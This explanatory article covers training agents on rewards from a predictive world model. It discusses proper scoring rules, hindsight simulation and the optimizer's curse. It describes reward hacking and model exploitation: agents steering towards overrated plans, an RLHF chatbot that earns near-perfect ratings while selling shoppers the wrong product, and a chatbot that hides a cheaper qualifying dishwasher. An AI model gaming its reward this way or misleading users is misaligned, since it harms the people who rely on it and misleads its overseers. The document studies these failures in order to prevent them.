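# Keeping a predictive model accurate and honest when its predictions generate rewards

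## How a prediction becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system, or agent, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and is adjusted so that highly rewarded actions become more likely. In the simplest setting, the reward depends on the actual outcome of the agent's actions. For example, a chess program plays a game to the end and receives a point if it wins.

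In some systems, an agent's reward comes from a forecast. A second model, the predictor, takes the agent's proposed action and reports what would probably follow, and the agent's reward depends on that report. Machine-learning researchers usually call such a predictor a world model. Developers use one to save time and money and to avoid breaking things. But the agent then learns to do whatever the predictor rates well. The developer therefore needs an accurate predictor whose reports match its own estimates, and has to build the incentives that produce one.

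### The loop

One turn of the loop has four steps.

1. The agent proposes an action: a mouse movement, an edit to a file, a plan for a repair.
2. The predictor reports the likely outcome. The report may be a simulated continuation, such as the next frames of a video, or a bare probability.
3. The evaluator turns the predicted outcome into a reward. A person can do this, or a fixed rule, or another model.
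4. The reward trains the agent. The training algorithm makes actions that earned more than expected more likely, and the others less likely.

The process involves real actions and outcomes only when the developer fits the predictor to records of them, and when somebody later carries out an action that the agent has learned to propose.

The predictor's output can take almost any form. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys predictors for agents built on language models, where the "world" is mostly text. These predictors take the current state and a candidate action and predict the webpage, terminal output or user reply that the action would produce. Other developers combine the evaluator with the predictor. The model in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) predicts the reward before the action runs, and learns from actions that did run.

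*Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey from Shanghai AI Laboratory and two universities, gives four reasons to use predicted outcomes instead of waiting for real ones. Real trials are slow and expensive, and they wear out robots. Many mistakes can't be undone, such as a web agent sending the wrong message. Real feedback arrives only after the agent acts, which is too late to help it compare options. And a developer can run a thousand copies of a simulation but has a limited number of robots. The survey also warns that a confidently wrong predictor can be worse than none. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes the danger that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable.

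### Learning from imagined trajectories

The best-known working version of the loop is the Dreamer family of agents, which learn video games and robot control. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) describes the method that Dreamer shares with several related agents. The agent acts in the real environment and stores its observations, actions and rewards. The developer trains the predictor on this data. Then the agent practises on trajectories that the predictor generates ("imagined" trajectories) and uses the predicted rewards to improve its policy, the rule by which it picks actions. The three stages repeat.

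So the predictor learns from real data and the policy learns from imagined data. Write $p_t$ for the predictor that best fits the data so far, and $J(p, \pi)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ would earn if predictor $p$ were correct. In the idealised form of the recipe, the agent looks for

$$\pi_t \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(p_t, \pi).$$

The true behaviour of the environment appears nowhere in that line. It matters only through $p_t$.

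Most versions train the predictor and the agent's behaviour separately. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced the second version of Dreamer, the predictor stays fixed while the agent learns its behaviour, so the agent's search for reward cannot alter the predictions. Mete and colleagues deliberately let reward influence the predictor. They add a training term that biases it towards high-reward futures, because an over-optimistic agent explores more. This bias is tolerable where the agent soon acts in the real game and collects data that correct it, but it would be a bad idea where nobody checks the predictions against real outcomes.

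The third Dreamer, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), handled over 150 tasks with one fixed configuration and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft from scratch. It played the game while it learned. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) instead trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without letting it interact with the game. They chose this restriction because running a partly trained robot in the physical world is often unsafe.

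Dreamer 4 trains in three phases. First the predictor learns to continue video, given the player's mouse and keyboard actions. Then the developers attach small output networks, called heads. One imitates the players' actions, and another predicts the reward for a given task. In the last phase, the predictor generates trajectories and the reward head, which is the loop's evaluator, scores them. Reinforcement learning updates the policy and a head that estimates future reward, while the large network underneath stays frozen.

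Hafner and colleagues also designed the agent so that its goals would not directly influence its forecasts. The policy and reward heads can access the predictor's internal state, but the predictor cannot access theirs, so a predicted future depends directly on the actions and not on the task that the agent is trying to complete. Half of the training mix consisted of recordings in which a player accomplished one of the tasks. The developers did not train the predictor on those recordings, "to avoid optimistic generations", presumably because a predictor trained mostly on successes would predict success too often.

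The agent then played 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found diamonds in 0.7%. An agent that started from a general vision-language model and only imitated human players made an iron pickaxe 11% of the time. Imitation that started from Dreamer 4's own predictor did better, and practice on imagined trajectories raised the success rates further. A human player completed 14 of 16 tasks inside the predictor's simulation, compared with 5 for the best earlier model, but the predictor kept only 9.6 seconds of context, and objects in the inventory sometimes changed by themselves. Training on predicted rewards evidently works despite a fair number of prediction errors, at least in a game where anyone can run the finished agent and check its results directly.

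### Hindsight simulation

A chatbot that gives advice has the forecasting problem even without a world model. Developers commonly tune chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare replies and the model earns reward for replies like the ones they preferred. A shopper who rates a conversation as soon as it ends has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and that guess is based mostly on what the chatbot just said. Training can therefore raise the ratings by making shoppers too hopeful.

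Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, took the guessing away from the rater. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the chatbot advises a user, the user decides, a world model simulates what comes of the decision, and only then does the evaluator give a rating. The difference comes down to whose beliefs the average runs over:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\,[U(s, z)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(\cdot \mid w)}\,[U(s, z)]$$

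Here $s$ is the state of the world (what the television on sale can do), $z$ is the user's state of mind after the conversation, and $U$ is how well the user can expect to fare. Ordinary feedback draws $s$ from the user's belief $b$, which the chatbot has influenced. Hindsight feedback draws $s$ from the simulator's belief $P$, which depends on the simulator's information $w$. The developer can keep the chatbot's words out of $w$, for example by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

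Liang and colleagues tested this in three simulated advice settings: a shop, restaurant recommendations and online courses. In the shop, the user has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and chooses among three products whose features only the chatbot can see. A purchase that misses the requirement scores −1 and no purchase scores 0. A purchase that meets it scores the lowest price at which a suitable product was on offer, divided by the price paid. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the evaluator and the world model, and produced 10,000 training comparisons per setting. These are the results for the shop with Llama-2-7B as the chatbot, trained by a standard reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO), with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

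| Feedback during training | User's rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate, no simulation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Immediate feedback produced a chatbot that users rated almost perfectly, even though it usually sold them the wrong thing. The bottom row is more interesting for a developer who has no stronger model, because it shows that using a weaker simulator reduced utility by only a third.

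Liang and colleagues found the same pattern when 200 real people shopped with a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained with either immediate feedback or hindsight. Right after the conversation, the two groups were about equally satisfied, at 3.74 out of 5 for immediate feedback and 3.69 for hindsight. Once participants learned whether the product met their requirement, satisfaction fell to 2.65 in the immediate-feedback group but was 3.71 in the hindsight group. The experimenters measured regret by whether buyers chose to return the item, and 64% of buyers in the immediate-feedback group did, compared with 23% in the hindsight group.

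This approach assumes that the simulator's errors do not depend on what the chatbot said. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator can then be wrong without giving the chatbot anything to gain by distorting the simulation. They are right about distortion, but $U$ still depends on $z$, since the conversation decides what the user buys. If the simulator overrates one product regardless of what anyone says, the chatbot can earn reward by steering users to that product without influencing the simulator. The simulator's task in the experiment was also fairly easy, since it only had to work out whether a purchased item had a listed feature.

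Liang and colleagues report a different kind of failure. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot, trained with hindsight, presented the $950 machine as the only one that qualified. The simulated outcome covered only the machine the customer bought, which did have adjustable racks, so nothing in it counted against the chatbot.

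### Accuracy and honesty

The predictor in the Dreamer agents fits recorded data, and its output is the only belief anyone can point to, so there is little reason to ask whether it believes its own forecasts. A capable language model in the same role may carry information that its answers do not convey, so we need to distinguish accuracy from honesty. Accuracy is agreement between the predictor's reports and what happens. Honesty is agreement between its reports and its beliefs, meaning the probabilities it actually assigns, so an honest report can still be wrong.

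The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* explains that honesty is worth having because an AI that people can trust to be honest might reliably supervise other models. A predictor whose reports set an agent's reward already does this kind of supervision.

Authors use "honest" in different ways. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a theoretical paper on getting models to report what they know, defines an honest answer as the value that is most probable given the model's beliefs. An honest answer can therefore be false if those beliefs are wrong. But the paper proves that a sufficiently capable model with enough knowledge of its environment is truthful whenever it is honest. A developer who rewards true answers in the hope of getting honest ones needs the converse, that a model is honest whenever it is truthful.

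In what follows, honesty means only that a predictor's report equals its belief. Elsewhere, "honest" describes a forecaster that is calibrated and non-strategic. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 40% of the events it puts at 40% happen, and non-strategic if it does not choose its reports for their effects. This definition mixes honesty with accuracy, because calibration is a matter of accuracy. A predictor that knew exactly which repairs would fail, but gave every repair the average success rate, would be perfectly calibrated while hiding nearly everything it knew.

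### A repair to a water network

The rest of the discussion uses one example, in which an agent proposes a repair to a town's water network. The predictor estimates a 0.4 probability that the repair will hold for a year. The evaluator simply sets the agent's reward equal to the probability that the predictor reports. Waiting a year for each training step would be impractical, so the agent receives its reward immediately.

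Suppose the belief is correct, and a rival plan would hold with probability 0.5, which the predictor reports correctly. If the predictor also reports 0.4 for the first repair, the agent earns more from the rival plan and learns to propose it, as the town wants.

Now let the predictor report 0.6 for the first repair. If the agent proposes that repair a fraction $q$ of the time and the rival plan otherwise, then

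$$\text{average reward} = 0.6q + 0.5(1-q) = 0.5 + 0.1q$$

$$\text{true chance of holding} = 0.4q + 0.5(1-q) = 0.5 - 0.1q$$

Training pushes $q$ upwards because a higher $q$ earns more reward. Each gain in reward lowers the chance that the town's pipes hold by an equal amount. At $q = 1$ the agent's recorded success rate is 60%, but only 40% of the repairs last the year. A smaller overstatement would not have harmed this particular choice, because the rival plan is still chosen at a reported 0.45.

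The agent would have learned the same thing if the predictor's actual estimate had been 0.6. The difference matters to the developer because better data or a better model can correct a mistaken estimate. More data will not help if the predictor already estimates 0.4 but reports 0.6. In that case, the developer has to look at what the predictor gains from each number it might report.

Two incentives affect that number. The first is the score for accuracy. At the end of the year, the developer sees whether the repair held and can score the report against the outcome. A proper scoring rule gives the highest expected score when the report equals the predictor's belief, so under such a rule the best report is 0.4. The second incentive is the reward that the report triggers. If the predictor gains anything when the agent does well, perhaps because a single training signal updates both models, that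 gain keeps growing as the report rises from 0.4 towards 1.

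## Scoring a forecast so that the truthful report pays best

Suppose for now that the predictor gains nothing from the agent's reward, so that the score for accuracy is its only incentive. The obvious scoring scheme fails. It pays whatever probability the predictor gave to the outcome that occurred: after a report of $q$, it pays $q$ if the repair holds and $1-q$ if it doesn't. A predictor that believes 0.4 then expects

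$$0.4q + 0.6(1-q) = 0.6 - 0.2q,$$

which is highest at $q = 0$. So it should claim that the repair is certain to fail. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call this kind of payment the linear score. They warn that it is intuitively appealing but encourages forecasters to exaggerate whatever they consider most likely.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the meteorologist Glenn Brier with making the first attempt, in 1950, to design a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". They credit the computer scientist John McCarthy with first clearly stating, in 1956, the property such a score needs.

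### Proper and strictly proper rules

From here on, $p$ is the predictor's belief that the repair will hold and $q$ is its report. Let $y$ be 1 if the repair holds and 0 if it fails, and let $S(q, y)$ be the payment. The predictor's expected score is

$$S(q; p) = p\,S(q, 1) + (1-p)\,S(q, 0).$$

The rule is proper if $S(p; p) \ge S(q; p)$ for every belief $p$ and every report $q$. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $q = p$.

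A proper scoring rule gives the predictor no reason to lie, but it can also give no reason to tell the truth. A flat fee, for example, is proper but pays the same for every report. The zero-one score is a less trivial example. It is 1 if the outcome that the report ranked as more likely occurs, and 0 otherwise. If the predictor believes the probability is 0.4, every report below 0.5 scores 0.6 on average, so the predictor does equally well by reporting 0.4 or 0.01.

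### The quadratic and logarithmic scores

Brier's rule, the quadratic score, pays $S(q, y) = -(q-y)^2$. The best possible payment is 0, for complete confidence in the right outcome. The expected score is

$$-p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = -p(1-p) - (q-p)^2.$$

The first term on the right depends only on the belief, so the predictor can't do anything about it. The second is the expected loss from misreporting, $(q-p)^2$, and it vanishes only at $q = p$. If the predictor believes 0.4, reporting 0.6 costs it 0.04, and reporting 0.45 costs only 0.0025. Small exaggerations are nearly free, which matters as soon as the predictor has something to gain from them. (Gneiting and Raftery add up the squared errors for both outcomes, "holds" and "fails", which doubles all these numbers and changes nothing else.)

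The logarithmic score pays the logarithm of the probability that the report gave to the actual outcome, $\ln q$ if the repair holds and $\ln(1-q)$ if it fails. The expected score $p \ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)$ has the slope

$$\frac{p}{q} - \frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which is positive below $q = p$, zero at $q = p$ and negative above it. Misreporting costs

$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

a quantity that statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a belief of 0.4 and a report of 0.6 it comes to about 0.08. Unlike the quadratic loss it has no upper limit, because a predictor that reports 0 for something that then happens loses an infinite amount.

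These are the expected scores of a predictor that believes 0.4:

| Report | Linear | Zero-one | Quadratic | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.40 | −∞ |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.60 | −0.28 | −0.78 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.60 | −0.24 | −0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.40 | −0.28 | −0.75 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.60 | −∞ |

The logarithmic score is also the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers ordinarily minimise when they train language models, as *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next.

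A language model's first training stage already uses a strictly proper scoring rule, but it scores forecasts of text. If the model writes "there is a 40% chance that the repair will hold", the rule has scored how well the model predicted that people would write "40%" in such a sentence, but nothing has yet scored the 40% against whether the repair held. A developer who wants to use the written number needs a separate reward for it.

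### Convex curves and their tangents

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and one construction produces all of them. For a fixed report $q$, the payment takes one of two values, depending on the outcome. The expected payment is the average of these values, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities under the belief $p$, so its graph against $p$ is a straight line. Each possible report has its own line, and a predictor with belief $p$ maximizes its expected payment by choosing the report whose line is highest at $p$.

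Let $G(p)$ be the expected score of a truthful predictor with belief $p$. For any fixed report, the expected score is a straight line in $p$. If truth is always a best choice, $G$ is the upper edge of all these lines, so it is convex, meaning that it never bends downwards. The line for report $q$ is a tangent that touches $G$ at $p = q$, where that report is truthful, and never rises above it.

The argument also runs in the other direction. Start with any convex curve $G$ with slope $G'$, draw the tangent at $q$, and read off its height at the two ends, where the outcome is certain:

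$$S(q,1) = G(q) + (1-q)\,G'(q), \qquad S(q,0) = G(q) - q\,G'(q).$$

A predictor that believes $p$ but reports $q$ expects a score of $G(q) + (p-q)G'(q)$, which is the height at $p$ of the tangent to $G$ at $q$. A truthful report has an expected score of $G(p)$, the height of the curve itself. Since a convex curve never falls below its tangents, lying can't raise the expected score, and if the curve has no straight stretches, lying always lowers it. The statistician Leonard Savage published this characterisation in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a rigorous and more general version. Given a mild condition on infinite scores, a scoring rule is proper exactly when its $G$ is convex, and strictly proper exactly when $G$ is strictly convex. Waghmare and Ziegel treat scores as penalties, so their version of the theorem has a concave curve.

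For the quadratic score, $G(p) = -p(1-p)$. The tangent at 0.6 has height −0.24 and slope 0.2, so its height at a belief of 0.4 is −0.28, as in the table. For the zero-one score, $G(p) = \max(p, 1-p)$, whose graph is a V. Reports of 0.01 and 0.4 lie on the same arm of the V and share a tangent, so they earn the same score whatever the outcome.

The developer can choose where the curve bends most, and a small misreport loses more expected score where the bend is sharper. Reporting $q$ when the true belief is a nearby $p$ lowers the expected score by roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}G''(p)(q-p)^2$. For the quadratic score, $G''$ is 2 everywhere. For the logarithmic score, it is $1/(p(1-p))$, which is 4 at a belief of one half and about 100 at a belief of 0.01. A developer who cares whether the risk of a burst main is 1% or 2% will therefore prefer the logarithmic score. The choice also matters when comparing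 predictors, because two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel note.

### What the guarantee assumes

The developer has to learn the outcome to score a forecast, so a forecast about a pipe that nobody inspects can't be scored. Renooij observes in *Forecast Verification and the Uncertain Truth* that existing scores, including Brier's, assume that someone can observe the outcome with certainty. If inspectors misjudge some of the repairs, the predictor's best report is the probability that the inspectors will say the repair held, which differs slightly from the probability that it did hold.

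The predictor must also have no stake in the reward that its report triggers, because the calculations above count only the score.

The report must not change the outcome. McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, quoted in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025): "We assume that neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". The principal here is the developer. If a report of 0.4 prompts the town to reinforce the pipe, the repair no longer has a 0.4 chance of holding. The derivations then fail, because they held $p$ fixed while $q$ varied.

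Finally, the predictor has to maximise its expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues assume a forecaster with explicit beliefs that does this. A neural network fits that description only roughly, because training pushes its parameters towards higher average scores on the training data and may stop well short of the maximum. Maximising expected score also differs from maximising the chance of getting the top score. If a developer tests twenty predictors and keeps only the one with the best score, a predictor optimising to be kept may do better with extreme reports, because an honest forecaster rarely comes first against nineteen others that exaggerate their confidence.

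### Scoring predictors against recorded outcomes

Many world models learn by maximum likelihood, which amounts to maximising the logarithmic score. In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that this objective often differs from what users want from a predictor, such as a correct next state or a realistic video frame. They add a second training stage that uses reinforcement learning. The predictor generates several candidate next states from a recorded state and action, and a fixed rule rewards each candidate by comparing it with the state that actually followed.

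Their first test used 31 text games. A small language model with 1.5 billion parameters had to predict the full state of the game after an action. It first learned by imitating answers from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. Reinforcement learning followed, with either a simple reward (1 for an exact match, 0 otherwise) or a reward tailored to the structure of the task. The table gives the share of exactly correct predictions on 2,954 test cases, split by whether the action changed anything:

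| Predictor | State unchanged | State changed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| With exact-match reward | 73.6% | 33.1% | 57.0% |
| With tailored reward | 83.7% | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4 | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |

The overall score nearly doubled, and the small model did almost as well as GPT-4. But judging by the figures, the action changed nothing in about 59% of the test cases, and these cases account for almost nine-tenths of the improvement. A predictor that sets an agent's reward has to be right about actions that do change something, and on those the gain was under ten percentage points.

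Wu and colleagues also found improvements in predicting web pages and robot videos. For web pages, the reward was an F1 score, which combines the share of predicted changes that were right with the share of real changes that were predicted. The score rose from 49.9% to 65.1%, and a web agent that used the predictor to compare actions completed 14.3% of its tasks instead of 12.1%. For videos of a robot arm, the share of predictions that merely repeated earlier frames fell from 48.6% to 9.9% after a few hundred training steps. The researchers also trained five copies of the video model, each on a different measure of image quality, and each copy generally did best on the measure used to train it.

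An exact-match reward has the same weakness as the zero-one score. A predictor that believes a state has probability $p$ has an expected reward of $p$ for outputting it, so it does best by always outputting the most likely state. If it believes the water repair has a 0.4 chance of holding, it maximizes its expected reward by simulating a failure every time. A developer who ran the simulation a hundred times would see a hundred failures instead of about sixty, and an agent trained on those simulations would get as little reward for this repair as for one with a 0.1 chance of holding. This does little harm in a game whose rules determine what happens next, but it matters more for a town's pipes, which are less predictable.

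### Paying a language model for its stated confidence

The remedy is to make the model state a probability and score that as well. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this for question answering. Their model reasons about a question, gives an answer, and then states its confidence $q$ that the answer is correct. With $c = 1$ for a correct answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

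$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

the usual reward for correctness plus a quadratic score for the confidence.

The two parts of the reward are compatible, even though a model could get a perfect confidence score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting 0. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the best confidence to report is $p$, and the expected reward is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This grows with $p$, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its probability honestly.

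Under the logarithmic score, a deliberately wrong answer could earn more than the model's best one. A model that reports its confidence $p$ honestly would have an expected reward of $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is negative for any $p$ between 0 and about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so a model that was 50% sure of its best answer would do better to give a wrong one. Giving correctness more weight narrows the range of $p$ where this happens but never eliminates it. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded proper rules avoid the problem if the reward for correctness is large enough relative to the score.

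They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They measured calibration by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and accuracy.

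Training on correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37. The model seems to have claimed near-certainty every time: its average squared error, also 0.37, matched the share of answers it got wrong, and its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. With the confidence score added, accuracy was 62.1% and the calibration error fell to 0.03.

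Calibration improved, but the improvement is easy to overrate. A model that answered 62.1% of questions correctly and always reported 62.1% confidence would have no calibration error and an average squared error of about 0.235. The trained model's squared error was 0.21, so it had learned only to a modest extent to tell its good answers from its bad ones. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, its calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained on correctness alone and 0.40 for the original model. That is still a large error for anyone who wants to use the stated confidence as a reward.

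A training algorithm can also undo the effect of a proper rule. Wu and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several outputs for one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a developer applies GRPO to reports on the water repair, scored by the quadratic rule against the one recorded outcome. Raising the report slightly from $q$ brings a gain proportional to $2(1-q)$ if the repair held and a loss proportional to $2q$ if it failed. If such repairs hold with probability $p$, the expected gain and loss balance at $q = p$. But the spread of rewards within the group is proportional to the same factor, $2(1-q)$ or $2q$, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Each success then raises the report as much as each failure lowers it, so if 40% of repairs hold, the report drifts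 towards 0, as it would under the linear score.

A developer can avoid this by leaving out the division. Damani and colleagues used a modified version of the algorithm, and their groups could include both correct and incorrect answers, so the cancellation doesn't directly apply to their experiment.

### Beliefs and knowledge

A proper scoring rule gives the highest expected score to the report that matches the predictor's belief, however poor that belief is. Suppose that half of all proposed repairs are sound and hold with probability 0.7, while the other half are shoddy and hold with probability 0.1. A predictor that can't distinguish them reports 0.4 for each and has an expected quadratic score of −0.24. A predictor that can distinguish them reports 0.7 and 0.1 and has an expected score of −0.15 on average. Both predictors are honest and calibrated, but only the second is useful to a developer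 who has to reward good repairs.

The rule pays the better-informed predictor 0.09 more per forecast, but this may not cover the cost of getting the better information. In a letter about his 1956 paper, McCarthy (1981) separated the problem of getting a weatherman to state his actual probabilities from the problem of getting him to carry out the costly experiments that his customer would have chosen. His solution to the second problem amounted to selling the weatherman the customer's business, together with a fair side bet on the weather, so that the weatherman would collect the full value of better information and bear its full cost.

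For an AI predictor, the experiment might be a longer simulation or more reasoning before it answers. If the effort of telling sound repairs from shoddy ones is equivalent to losing 0.1 from its score on each forecast, the predictor will skip the work and honestly report 0.4. A developer can make the work worthwhile by multiplying every score by ten, which doesn't change the best report for any given belief.

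Rewarding truthful reports cannot make a predictor accurate about something it has no way to learn. Wu and colleagues compared their video predictors by drawing samples from each and keeping the best. With one sample, the predictor trained by reinforcement learning won easily, and it even beat the best of five from the original model. The original caught up by a hundred samples and then moved ahead. Reinforcement learning had apparently made good predictions more frequent without adding many that the original model could not already produce. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the gains extend to actions unlike those in the recordings. A predictor trained on routine repairs may be badly wrong about an unusual one, even if it reports its belief honestly.

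## Prediction errors that corrupt the reward

A predictor can be honest and accurate on average and still produce rewards that teach the agent to choose badly. Average accuracy is measured over every detail of an outcome, while the reward may depend on only one. Training also moves the agent towards plans that the predictor overrates, so the plans it picks are not a random sample.

### Accuracy about the wrong details

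*Predict the Reward, Not the World* works through a small example. An agent has written two programs and has to choose one. Running a program would produce a log with eleven yes-or-no entries. One entry records whether the program succeeded, and the other ten record details that don't affect the reward. The predictor is deliberately crude. It has one number per program, which it uses as the probability of "yes" for all eleven entries. Under the logarithmic score, the best number is the average rate of "yes" across the log:

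$$\hat\theta_A = \frac{0.8 + 10 \times 0.1}{11} \approx 0.16, \qquad \hat\theta_B = \frac{0.3 + 10 \times 0.9}{11} \approx 0.85.$$

Program A succeeds with probability 0.8 and program B with probability 0.3, but the evaluator reads 0.16 for A and 0.85 for B, so it chooses B every time. The regret, or expected reward lost by the wrong choice, is 0.5. The predictor still gets about 84% of the log right if it guesses the more likely value for each entry. If the developer had fitted the same predictor to the success entry alone, it would have predicted 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B.

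A single irrelevant entry would be enough to cause the mistake, since the fitted numbers would then be 0.45 and 0.60. A predictor that could give each entry its own probability, instead of one number per program, would not have this problem. Large networks are far more flexible, but their capacity and data are still limited, and in a long log the few entries that decide the reward make up a small part of the training loss. The example does not show how often the failure happens.

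Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Frontier* that developers can infer little about a prediction error's effect on a decision from its size. Suppose one repair holds with probability 0.50 and another with 0.49, and the predictor reports 0.50 and 0.51. The error of 0.02 in the second probability reverses the ranking. Suppose instead that the predictor gets the success probabilities right but always predicts the wrong colour for the new pipe. Every outcome it predicts is then false, the largest possible error by the usual measure, but every reward is still correct.

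The loss from the reversal in this example is only 0.01. In general, if no report is off by more than $\varepsilon$, picking the highest report loses at most $2\varepsilon$. The developer would need the error to be small for every plan the agent might propose, and a small average error doesn't guarantee that.

In experiments, more accurate predictors have not always led to better choices. In *Learning from World Feedback*, a paper at an ICML 2026 workshop, Wang (2026) trained four kinds of predictor for a simulated robot that crosses a room full of obstacles. The most accurate had half the prediction error of the least accurate, but the robot crashed in 12% of episodes with the most accurate and 14% with the least. With the second most accurate, it crashed in 38%. The planner is probably part of the reason. Its basic cost function included the distance to the goal and a small penalty for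 effort, but no penalty for hitting an obstacle, so better forecasts could do little to prevent crashes.

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, corrupted the predictions on purpose. They trained a language model to predict what it would observe next in a text game about household tasks. For one copy they replaced the correct observations with real observations from unrelated moments. These are the results when the game supplied a list of possible actions:

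| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% |
| Correct observations | 57.0% | 37.3% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% |

The copy with mismatched observations predicted worse than the untrained model but kept almost nine-tenths of the improvement in task success. The trained models compared more candidate actions and repeated themselves less, regardless of what they had learned about the game. One model both predicted and acted in this experiment, so it doesn't measure what happens when a separate predictor sets the rewards. But it does show that an agent's improvement isn't evidence that its predictions are accurate.

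### How the agent finds favourable errors

Suppose the agent in the water example considers 100 repair plans, and every one of them truly has a 0.4 probability of holding. The predictor's errors are unbiased and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, so its reports are right on average. But the agent earns most from the plan with the highest report. The largest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average, so that plan gets a report of about

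$$0.4 + 0.1 \times 2.51 \approx 0.65.$$

The highest report would be about 0.54 with 8 plans and about 0.72 with 907. Errors of this size lower the predictor's expected accuracy, measured by the quadratic score, by only 0.01, from −0.24 to −0.25, but they raise the agent's best available reward by 0.25.

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which credits the idea to Smith and Winkler (2006) among others, gives a formula that also covers plans of differing quality. If the reports have standard deviation $\sigma$, a share $h^2$ of their variance reflects real differences between plans, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, then the best-looking plan's report overstates its true value by

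$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K.$$

Suppose the true probabilities also vary around 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then $h^2$ is one half and $\sigma$ is about 0.14. The best-looking of 100 plans has a reported probability of about 0.75 but a true probability of about 0.58. So the town does gain from the search, though less than the agent's reward suggests.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), on the analysis of experiments, distinguishes overestimating the chosen option from choosing the wrong option, which is what does the harm. Wrong choices become likely when the predictor is more accurate about some kinds of plan than others, because the agent moves towards the plans with the least accurate predictions. Suppose the agent can choose either a routine repair that holds with probability 0.5 or one of the 100 plans that hold with probability 0.4. The predictor's reports on the repair are off by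 only about 0.02, but the best-looking of the 100 plans gets about 0.65, so the agent will almost always prefer one of those.

A well-trained predictor can avoid part of this problem. If it has learned how much plans really vary, it can move each report towards the average. In the example with varied plans, it would correctly report 0.58 for the best-looking plan. A proper scoring rule rewards this adjustment because the adjusted reports are more accurate. However, the adjustment is right only for the mix of plans in the training data, and the agent's proposals change as it learns. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate, stable and calibrated on data from randomly assigned treatments, but the treatment it rates best achieves nothing.

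Reinforcement-learning researchers call the agent's use of such errors model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026) defines it as finding transitions that the learned model gets wrong and using them to get high predicted returns that don't carry over to the real environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses a broader definition, under which a predictor is exploitable if it ranks one policy strictly above another that is actually better. The paper proves that exploitability in this sense is essentially unavoidable when the agent has a large set of policies to choose from. The definition includes reversals as small as 0.49 against 0.50, so the theorem doesn't imply that exploitation will do much harm.

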